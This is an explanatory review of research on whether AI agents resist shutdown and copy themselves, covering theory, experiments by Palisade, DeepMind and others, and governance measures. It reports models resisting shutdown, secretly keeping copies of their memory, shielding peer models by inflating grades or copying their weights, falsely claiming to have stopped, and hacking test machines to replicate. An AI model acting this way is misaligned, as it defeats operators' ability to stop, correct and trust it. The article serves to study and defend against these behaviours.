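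Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He argues that developers could not be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation, because they cannot yet predict or explain AI systems' behaviour well enough. Thorstad answers that an agent that obeys imperfectly is still far from one that would cause a global catastrophe after being emphatically told not to. He may be right about catastrophes, but a company would have a serious problem with an agent that ignored one stop order in a hundred, even if it threatened nobody's survival.

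### What applies to language models

Developers train language models first to predict text and then, typically, with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. These rewards shape the model during training, but developers don't design the finished model to calculate a total score before each tool call.

The exact results about utility functions and the off-switch game therefore don't predict how such a model will behave. Thornley's theorems come closer, because they only require the agent to act as if it had stable preferences. But language models can give different answers to the same question, as Claude Code's reviewer did when it judged the same actions three times. If an agent's choices are too inconsistent to meet the theorems' conditions, the theorems don't apply to it, but the agent may still be unsafe.

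Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that all reward functions that fit an agent's training equally well are equally likely to be learned, and showed that in some new situations most of them would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that trained models generalise from similar cases, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. This is a strong objection to treating the reward functions as equally likely. It also gives developers a reason to include many stop orders in training, so that the model has similar cases to generalise from.

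Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee covers Q-learning and their modified version of Sarsa. They left open whether it could extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and which developers commonly use to train language models. As in the warehouse example, training can favour whatever behaviour avoids interruptions if interrupted runs earn less reward than completed ones. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data doesn't reliably solve this, because it can also bias what the agent learns.

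The requirements for corrigibility carry over most easily to language models, because they describe an agent's behaviour rather than its inner workings. An operator can check whether subagents obey a stop order, or whether an agent reports a broken stop button, without knowing whether the model has anything like a utility function. The argument that an unfinished goal gives an agent a reason to keep running might also apply to a model that has learned to complete tasks. Theory alone cannot settle whether a particular model will resist shutdown, so researchers have begun to give language models shutdown notices mid-task.

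## Whether current models accept being shut down

The best-known of these experiments comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 language models simple maths problems to solve on an isolated computer. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the set unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. The researchers varied the wording and position of the shutdown instructions over more than 100,000 trials.

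According to ScienceAlert, eight of the 13 models given no instruction about shutdown resisted it, meaning they prevented or evaded it. In the team's first experiments in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs without such an instruction, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 never did. Telling models to allow the shutdown usually reduced resistance. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that under stricter instructions, resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 to 97 percent, the highest rate in the study. A small replication published by BlueDot Impact found that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown.

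Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This was unexpected because a system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank what the user writes. A company would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt, where it may provide less protection than the company expects.

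### Google DeepMind's reply

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a simpler explanation for Palisade's early results. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
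| Instruction that shutdown outranks everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The measure is strict enough that a model failed if it first looked around or tried to save its answers, so the 7 percent doesn't mean the model interfered in all of the other 93 percent of runs.

In the runs where the model resisted shutdown despite the instruction to allow it, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the problems or at least save its progress. In 89 percent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. The clearer wording also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The team concluded that the models had misunderstood which instruction took priority. It did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation,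 but considered this test too sensitive to wording to detect one.

However, the clearer prompt also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently to comply. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from explaining how to accept the shutdown.

Palisade's researchers agreed that a drive to complete the task explained the behavior better than a drive to survive, and said they had never claimed otherwise. But they argued that ambiguous instructions could not fully explain it. Some models still interfered after reading that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and ambiguity doesn't explain why instructions worked less well in the system prompt. They also reported that DeepMind's wording did not eliminate resistance in their own tests. DeepMind had tried Palisade's clearer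 prompts and found them less effective than its own, which it took as more evidence that small changes in wording matter.

The two sides still disagree about how worrying this is. In the discussion below DeepMind's post, critics pointed out that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is behaving as theorists had predicted. Defenders replied that a prompt can also limit the goals it gives a model, whereas a goal that the model carried from one conversation to the next would be much harder to control. Palisade's test gives little evidence of goals that persist in this way.

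### Acting as if a grader were watching

Another explanation is the way developers train reasoning models. Much of that training uses maths and programming problems that software can mark automatically. On this view, a model keeps acting as if it were still being marked only on finishing the task, so it treats a shutdown notice as an obstacle to get around.

One informal test of this idea rewrote Palisade's prompt as a scoring rule. The model would earn points for the maths until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for letting the shutdown happen. Adding a statement that the model would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance. This result fits a habit of maximising a score better than a drive to survive.

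The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Self-preservation | Ambiguous instructions | Habit of finishing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt clearly puts shutdown first | Some resistance remains | Resistance ends | Some resistance remains |
| The task is already finished | Resistance continues | Resistance ends | Resistance ends |
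| Shutdown becomes permanent deletion | Resistance rises | No change | No change |
| The cost falls on something other than the model | Resistance falls | No change | No change |

The first change helps show whether resistance comes from ambiguity or habit, but the results conflict, since resistance ended in DeepMind's tests but not in Palisade's. With the second change, all three of DeepMind's models accepted shutdown once they had finished. The third made no difference in DeepMind's tests, though Schlatter and colleagues found a modest rise in resistance among models that already resisted. The maths test therefore provides little evidence of self-preservation, but it did not include the fourth change.

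*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to judge the same upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its successor. Because the facts stay the same, a changed verdict suggests bias. However, the test records only what a model says it would choose.

### Who bears the cost

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, also tested actions. In 142 simulated scenarios, a person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or report its own fault. The researchers count it as self-preservation if the agent acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. They tested 15 models and built four pairs of scenarios in which the decision is the same but who or what would lose out is different.

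| Decision | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling records to train a monitoring tool | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or an employee |
| Answering a knowledge test honestly | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Deleting the agent's own memory | 54% if it holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% if it doesn't |
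| Applying a rule for cutting costs | 51% if the agent would go | 64% if an ordinary tool would go |

The first two pairs are the best evidence here that agents sometimes treat a threat to themselves differently, because neither ambiguity nor a habit of finishing tasks would explain the gap. In the third, agents resisted on behalf of other people. In the fourth, they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, although the difference was not statistically significant.

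Reducing the threat from permanent deletion to restriction also helped, lowering the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the required step from 24 to 12 percent. DeepMind had already told the agent in its prompt that shutdown took priority, while these scenarios left the decision to the agent, which may explain why the two results appear to conflict.

None of this shows where the behaviour comes from, because a model that had learned from fiction how a threatened AI behaves would produce the same pattern as one with a preference of its own.

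### Protecting another model

An agent may also have to shut down another agent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, April 2026) describes a study of this by researchers at two University of California campuses. They placed seven models in a fictional company, OpenBrain, and had each one either grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Company documents described how the two models had worked together before, but the agent was never asked to protect its peer.

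All seven models protected a peer to some extent, for example by inflating its grades. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the documents described a good working relationship with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 percent of trials. A peer's presence also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials on average with a peer present and 1 percent without. Unusually, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The later conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, added Claude Opus 4.5 and found the behaviour in all eight models.

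The main objection is that the scenarios are fictional and invite role-play. A model that reads about a trusted partner facing deletion may just be continuing the story. The researchers list role-playing among the possible explanations, along with "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They also repeated some tests in harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights, though the story was no more realistic.

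Another objection is that prompts in such tests push models towards misbehaviour. In March 2026 Google DeepMind found that scheming for self-preservation nearly disappeared when prompts did not stress the assigned goal's importance. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

The headline percentages are also the highest rates, from particular models and conditions. A replication on five of the models confirmed that they protected cooperative peers more, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by over 20 percentage points. Four models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as they protected an AI facing shutdown. This supports the explanation that models are generally reluctant to harm others, rather than loyal to other AI systems. Whatever the motive, a company that uses one agent to evaluate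 another should check the grades.

### Less dramatic tests

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems by using seven realistic office and computing tasks, a few of which involved an approaching shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. The ten models tested took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases.

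The rate of rule-breaking rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official route could not succeed. Stressing that the task was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern is consistent with a habit of finishing tasks, but the 5.1 percent figure covers several kinds of rule-breaking, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance.

A shutdown scenario in Anthropic's summer 2026 case studies suggests that a model may resist shutdown to preserve itself. Lynch and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully if its operator ordered a shutdown. When the operator did, the model first saved copies of its memory files outside the operator's control. The operator told it to remove them, but it secretly kept another copy. Its written reasoning referred to its own continuity, which a wish to finish its task doesn't easily explain. But this is a single transcript from a search for bad behaviour,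 with no estimate of how often it happens.

The same report says that Anthropic has made substantial progress on its 2025 tests, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Part of that progress may depend on models recognising the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

### Direct orders in late 2026

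*ShutdownMod* (October 2026), the largest recent test of direct stop orders, sent 63,000 requests to seven models partway through recorded work. When the models could check the operator's signature, they failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one programming benchmark, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent of tests using recorded sessions with real developers.

The table gives results from the benchmark with the highest rate. The last column covers false shutdown requests that the researchers hid in data the agent was reading. The right response to these requests was to continue.

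| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden false request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

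Some apparent resistance is probably caution about who sent the shutdown request. Without a signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly every request, genuine or false. A low rate of resistance is therefore not a good result by itself if anyone can stop the agent.

In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was valid. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. It also treated a warning about its token budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to work faster. Both responses seem to come from a habit of finishing tasks.

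These tests measure only how an agent responds to a shutdown order it has received. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The researchers also blocked any further commands, so they could not see whether an agent would have gone on to interfere with a real shutdown.

### Has resistance declined?

Models from the leading American companies now obey almost every direct, verifiable order in these tests. This result does not show whether models have improved on Grok 4's 97 percent resistance, because Palisade tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown mechanism, while *ShutdownMod* asked them to stop. A fair comparison would run Palisade's test on the late 2026 models.

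Zhang and colleagues compare older and newer models on the same scenarios, with uneven results. Across all 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of runs, and in 70 percent of those cases the required step never happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64 percent, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4 percent. But Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 percent, well above the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of that was delay, including handing the decision back to the person. The researchers count handing it back as self-preservation because the person had delegated the decision, although asking again can be reasonable.

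Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior depended heavily on the situation. When it could verify the order to stop, it failed to stop in about 1 percent of *ShutdownMod*'s tests or fewer, but it showed self-preservation in 64 percent of the scenarios that let it make a decision about itself. Those scenarios deliberately combined several pressures, and the simulated person went silent after delegating the decision. Among the nine kinds of decision, accepting shutdown ranked near the middle for self-preservation. Giving up access or computing power ranked highest, with self-preservation in 69 percent of runs.

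The evidence supports concern about particular models and set-ups more than it supports a general claim that AI refuses to be turned off. Thorstad argues that substantially more evidence is needed to show that shutdown resistance threatens a catastrophe.

### A design both sides can accept

DeepMind and Palisade both found that small changes in wording can change whether a model accepts shutdown. Prompts should therefore state that a valid stop order takes priority over the task and explain what to do with unfinished work. But DeepMind did not claim that its wording would work in other settings, and Palisade found models that resisted very clear instructions, so operators still need a stop mechanism outside the agent's reach.

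Operators should also make stopping the default. In Zhang and colleagues' main scenarios, the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself, and in 24 percent of runs it blocked the step to preserve itself. When the step would happen unless the agent intervened, the rate fell to about 16 percent, even though agents objected more often.

An agent's statement that it has stopped is not enough to confirm that it has. In 35 percent of the runs with self-preservation, agents promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9 percent they falsely claimed to have taken it. Confirmation should come from the systems that the agent was using.

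## Limits on agents copying themselves

Self-replication means that an agent sets up further running copies of itself. A copy may therefore still be running elsewhere after an operator has confirmed that the agent has stopped. People use the term for three different events, only one of which would normally defeat a shutdown.

### Helpers, extra instances and copied weights

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent cannot keep up during a sale. It could hand the refund requests to a subagent, use the shop's cloud account to start five more instances of itself, or copy its model's weights to a stranger's server and run the model there.

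| | What the agent sets up | Where it runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper agent | A subagent with part of the task | Inside the same harness | The operator |
| Extra instance | Another copy of the agent's software, often using the same model over a network | The operator's own account | The operator, the cloud company or the model's developer |
| Copied weights | The model itself, with a harness to run it | A machine the operator doesn't control | Whoever controls that machine, once somebody finds the copy |

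A closed model such as Claude or GPT runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and the harness of an agent built on it sends each request there. An extra instance of the agent that escaped its operator's control would stop working if those servers refused its requests. But anyone who has a copy of the model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting its developer, and a running copy can make more copies.

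Helper agents and extra instances can also keep running after a shutdown if nobody kept a record of them. But they use the operator's own account, so they show up in the account's logs and on its bill.

### RepliBench

Researchers separately measure an agent's ability to copy itself and its tendency to do so. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, getting a copy running on a new machine and keeping it running for a long time. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50 percent on 15 families, and on 9 when only the hardest version of each family was counted.

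The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model with a 7 percent chance of success per attempt would score 52 percent. This measure is sensible if an agent can retry freely, but it overstates the agent's chances if one failure alerts somebody.

Success on separate tasks is also weak evidence that a model can complete the whole process. If each of the four parts independently worked half the time, all four would succeed in the same attempt about 6 percent of the time. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

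*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, still calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It compares RepliBench with another 2025 study, which found weak evidence that models could replicate. Neither study showed an agent replicating for long without help while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

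### Copies made under pressure

Some agents make copies of themselves that nobody asked for. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) placed agents in a cluster, a group of machines that one system manages together, and gave them instructions that did not mention copying. In one scenario, requests surged and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. Three instances were enough to do this. In the other, an automatic process kept removing the agent's instances, and the agent had to keep its service available.

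The study uses two metrics. Let nₜ be the number of copies the agent makes in trial t, N the number the task needs, and T the number of trials.

- **Overuse rate:** the number of trials in which nₜ > N, divided by T
- **Aggregate overuse count:** n₁ + n₂ + … + n_T

Suppose a task needs two new copies, and an agent makes 2, 2, 3 and 7 copies in four trials. It makes too many in two of the four trials, so its overuse rate is 50 percent. Despite its name, the aggregate overuse count includes every copy, even the necessary ones, so it is 14. The agent made 1 + 5 = 6 more copies than it needed.

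The researchers tested 21 agents built from 18 models, three of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each agent had ten trials per scenario. The table shows six of the agents.

| Agent | Overuse rate, heavy load | Count, heavy load | Overuse rate, instances removed | Count, instances removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 66 | 0% | 0 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 30% | 18 |
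| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 23 | 80% | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 | 60% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 90% | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once, and seven did so in at least half their trials. When the process removed instances, 11 agents made too many copies at least once, and eight did so in at least half their trials. An agent's ability to copy itself was a poor predictor of whether it would make too many copies. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every heavy-load trial, but Claude made exactly two copies each time, while Qwen averaged more than six. Their positions reversed when instances were removed, so a good result under one kind of pressure doesn't guarantee a good result under another.

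The counts are not comparable between scenarios. Qwen 2.5 72B made at least one copy in eight of its ten trials when the process removed instances, yet its count there is 0, which the published formula cannot produce. The overuse rates in that scenario also may not reflect any aim of surviving. The agent had instructions to keep the service available despite the removals, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if it set up a separate deployment that the removals could not reach. An agent that did so may have been following its instructions too eagerly.

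All the copies stayed inside the researchers' cluster. The closed models copied only the agent's software and settings, while the models themselves stayed on their developers' servers. By the distinction above, these were extra instances that an operator could have shut down.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources. The share of heavy-load trials with any copying fell from 90 to 20 percent for o4-mini and from 100 percent to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 100 to 90 percent for Qwen3 32B. Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself in every trial, according to the paper's results, although the text says the Claude models stopped completely. A quota in the cluster's settings would have restricted all four models.

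### Signs of an urge to escape

Evidence that models try to copy their own weights comes mostly from experiments that give them a strong reason to do so. In one experiment, researchers further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. In the peer-protection study, Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights, but this also depended on a fictional story.

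Without such a trigger, the behaviour seems rare. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, although the models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. InfoQ (2026) reports that the Claude models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 did not try to copy themselves to outside systems, although they had internet access.

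### The test of May 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 laboratory test by Palisade Research. The best model set up working copies on deliberately vulnerable machines in 81 percent of attempts.

That model was Claude Opus 4.6, and it installed copies of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weights of Claude and GPT are not public, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, so the researchers asked those models to install Qwen instead. The open models did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. Both percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Claude refused in four of its 40 runs and succeeded in 29 of the other 36.

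Outside experts urged caution in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had planted the weaknesses. The model files were also large, about 119 gigabytes for one of the Qwen models, and moving them across a monitored network should attract attention. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, was more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping on their own.

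Air and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their machines had no intrusion detection, the agents knew which machine to target, and few servers on the open internet have the graphics processors that a large model needs. They respond to the concern about visibility by saying that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

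Their strongest evidence is how quickly models have improved. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent on the same test. The test shows that some models can replicate themselves when the obstacles are low. It doesn't measure how often an agent would succeed against a defended network, or how often one would try without being asked.

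### Smaller models, cheaper machines

The objection about size is weaker for small models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether open models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, completed the whole process in a simplified simulation, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials.

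Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They expect copies of such models to spread slowly, doubling in number over a period of days. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month, as long as there were enough suitable devices.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes a reply from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux. He pointed out that the test software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines did not require a password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, and the small models failed anyway. He is right that no small model has yet copied itself onto everyday devices. The forecast is about an easy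 version of the task, so even if it comes true, it would not show that small models can replicate on real household devices.

### What each limit would stop

No single limit covers all three kinds of replication.

| Limit | Helper agents | Extra instances | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on instances and spending | Stops excess | Stops excess | No effect once a copy is outside |
| Approval before a new agent starts | Stops unapproved ones | Stops unapproved ones | No effect once a copy is outside |
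| Protection of weights | No effect | No effect | Stops copying of closed models |
| Outbound network limits | No effect | Stop instances on outside machines | Slow or stop the transfer |
| Identity checks by sellers of computing power | No effect | Make new accounts harder to open | Make it harder to rent a machine |

Limits on the number of instances, like limits on spending, have to apply to an agent and all its copies combined. Suppose each agent may start three others. After five generations there could be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents, none of which has broken the rule. A combined cap of ten would keep the total at ten or fewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on population, resources and cumulative spending, and suggests deploying only models that cannot yet replicate on their own. It acknowledges that judging where that ability begins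 is mostly a job for AI developers and safety researchers.

Requiring a person to approve each new agent would cause the same fatigue as other approval prompts, since an agent can start helpers faster than a person can read about them. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that organisations set the conditions in advance and have software register each new agent when it is created. The proposal would forbid unregistered replication, and the responsible company could be liable for whatever an unregistered copy did. Registered agents would also report any unregistered ones they encountered, but operators shouldn't rely on those reports, because models protected their peers in experiments.

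**Protecting a model's weights** means keeping them on machines that agents cannot read from and giving few people or programs access. This matters most for closed models, because the developer could not control a copy taken elsewhere. It does not help with open models, whose weights anyone can already download.

**Outbound network limits** rely on a model being much larger than its answers. If a server could send only one megabyte per second, a 119-gigabyte model file would take 33 hours to leave. Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, 5 terabytes would take 58 days, which gives a security team far longer to notice. The limit has to apply to the machine that holds the weights, and it fails if an agent can change it or find another connection. It also can't stop an outside machine from downloading an open model from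 a public website.

**Identity checks** require sellers of computing power to find out who their customers are, as banks do. RepliBench suggests these checks were a real obstacle to agents in 2025. But a person can pass the check on an agent's behalf, and the checks don't protect computers that an agent breaks into, as happened in the May 2026 test. Ordinary security, including passwords on household devices, is a better defence against break-ins.

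Developers of closed models can guard the weights and refuse service to a runaway instance. Nobody can do either once an open model is copying itself on other people's machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no party would have the authority to shut down such a population of copies.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a statement listing red lines, things that no AI system should do. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed it. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

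In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as one example.

Read literally, the Beijing wording covers even an agent that starts an extra instance on its operator's account without asking, which may be harmless. It also prohibits the ability to replicate without approval, whether or not a system ever uses it. In the May 2026 test, a person had asked for the copies, so the models had approval, but they needed no further help to make them. This would be prohibited if "approval and assistance" means a person's involvement at each step, but not if it means permission at the start. An enforceable rule would have to specify which is meant, and should probably focus on copies that run outside anyone's control.

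### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their own rules on replication. OpenAI's published explanation confirms this for OpenAI, but the evidence on Anthropic is less direct.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, assigned models to safety levels with increasingly strict protections. A model belonged at the third level, ASL-3, if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", and reaching it no longer required ASL-3 protections. A critic complained in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company had not explained the change.

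According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. The policy's structure is consistent with that, since it is organised around published risk reports and leaves the safety levels to an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has the same structure. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These reasons apply to the whole policy and don't explain why replication in particular should matter less.

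Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has separated Tracked Categories, such as biological and chemical risks, from Research Categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts autonomous replication in the Research Categories, which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria" for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI still develops tests for Research Categories, but Air and colleagues note that replication no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

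OpenAI's reasoning is open to challenge. A model that spreads beyond anyone's control would clearly cause irreversible harm, so OpenAI presumably doubted whether the danger was plausible or measurable. The 2026 tests have strengthened the case that it is both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the principle itself, arguing that a company cannot defend only against moves it can describe in detail, especially when the threat is autonomous replication.

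Anthropic and OpenAI both still address self-replication. Anthropic researchers ran the October 2026 tests on small models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the inability to reliably shut a model down in its definition of loss of control, which would cover an escaped copy. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory still lists self-replication as a separate risk. Its February report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services.

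## What laws and official guidance require

Governments have begun to ask for many of these safeguards, but mostly as recommendations. Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and delete customer records, either of which may be irreversible. As of early December 2026, none of the AI-specific instruments in the table requires the shop to have a person approve either action or to be able to stop the agent.

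| Instrument | Status | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that deploy agents |
| China's Implementation Opinions on agents | Government policy without penalties of its own | Officials first, then companies |
| China's mandatory standard on agent security | In drafting | Agents offered to the public |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, with its start postponed to December 2027 or later | Providers of high-risk systems |
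| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of the most expensive models |
| US federal bills | Proposals | Developers of advanced models |

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore's government launched its framework on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance that recommends measures. The current edition is version 1.5, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published it in May and updated it in June after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework usually states that organisations "should consider" a measure, and it sets no deadline or penalty.

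The framework recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Checkpoint | Example in the framework | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes action | Editing sensitive data | Changing a customer's bank details |
| Irreversible action | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Deleting a record, issuing a refund |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work | Reading staff salaries |
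| Limit set by the user | Purchases above a chosen amount | Refunds above $100 |

Read literally, the second row would have staff approve every refund and the email confirming it. But elsewhere IMDA describes an arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount. The framework leaves the shop to set that amount and to decide when a refund counts as irreversible.

Its case studies show that companies can apply the same advice very differently. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles the mildest 60 percent without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent, and does not touch the remaining 10 percent. A shop that copied this scheme might automate small refunds, have staff approve large ones and prevent the agent from deleting anything permanently.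 Tencent's coding agent asks for approval before it runs a shell command, but by default that approval is permanent for the command or project, unless a later command looks suspicious.

In the framework, IMDA also asks organisations to check whether their reviewers are still paying attention. People often stop paying attention when they approve many requests in a row. Version 1.5 added two measures: how often reviewers reject or change an action, and how quickly they respond. Very fast responses or a low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving automatically, but the shop's rejection rate could also be low because most refund requests are justified. The shop would learn more by occasionally inserting a refund request that staff should refuse, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. IMDA does not set a threshold at which oversight counts as having failed.

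The framework suggests denying an action by default if no reviewer can be reached, so the shop's agent would hold risky refunds overnight. It also recommends having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline and, for catastrophic failures, termination with a fallback. It does not specify how quickly the agent must stop, or whether stopping it must also cancel refunds already waiting at the payment company.

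IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt, so an agent that does not need to delete records should not have access to a deletion tool.

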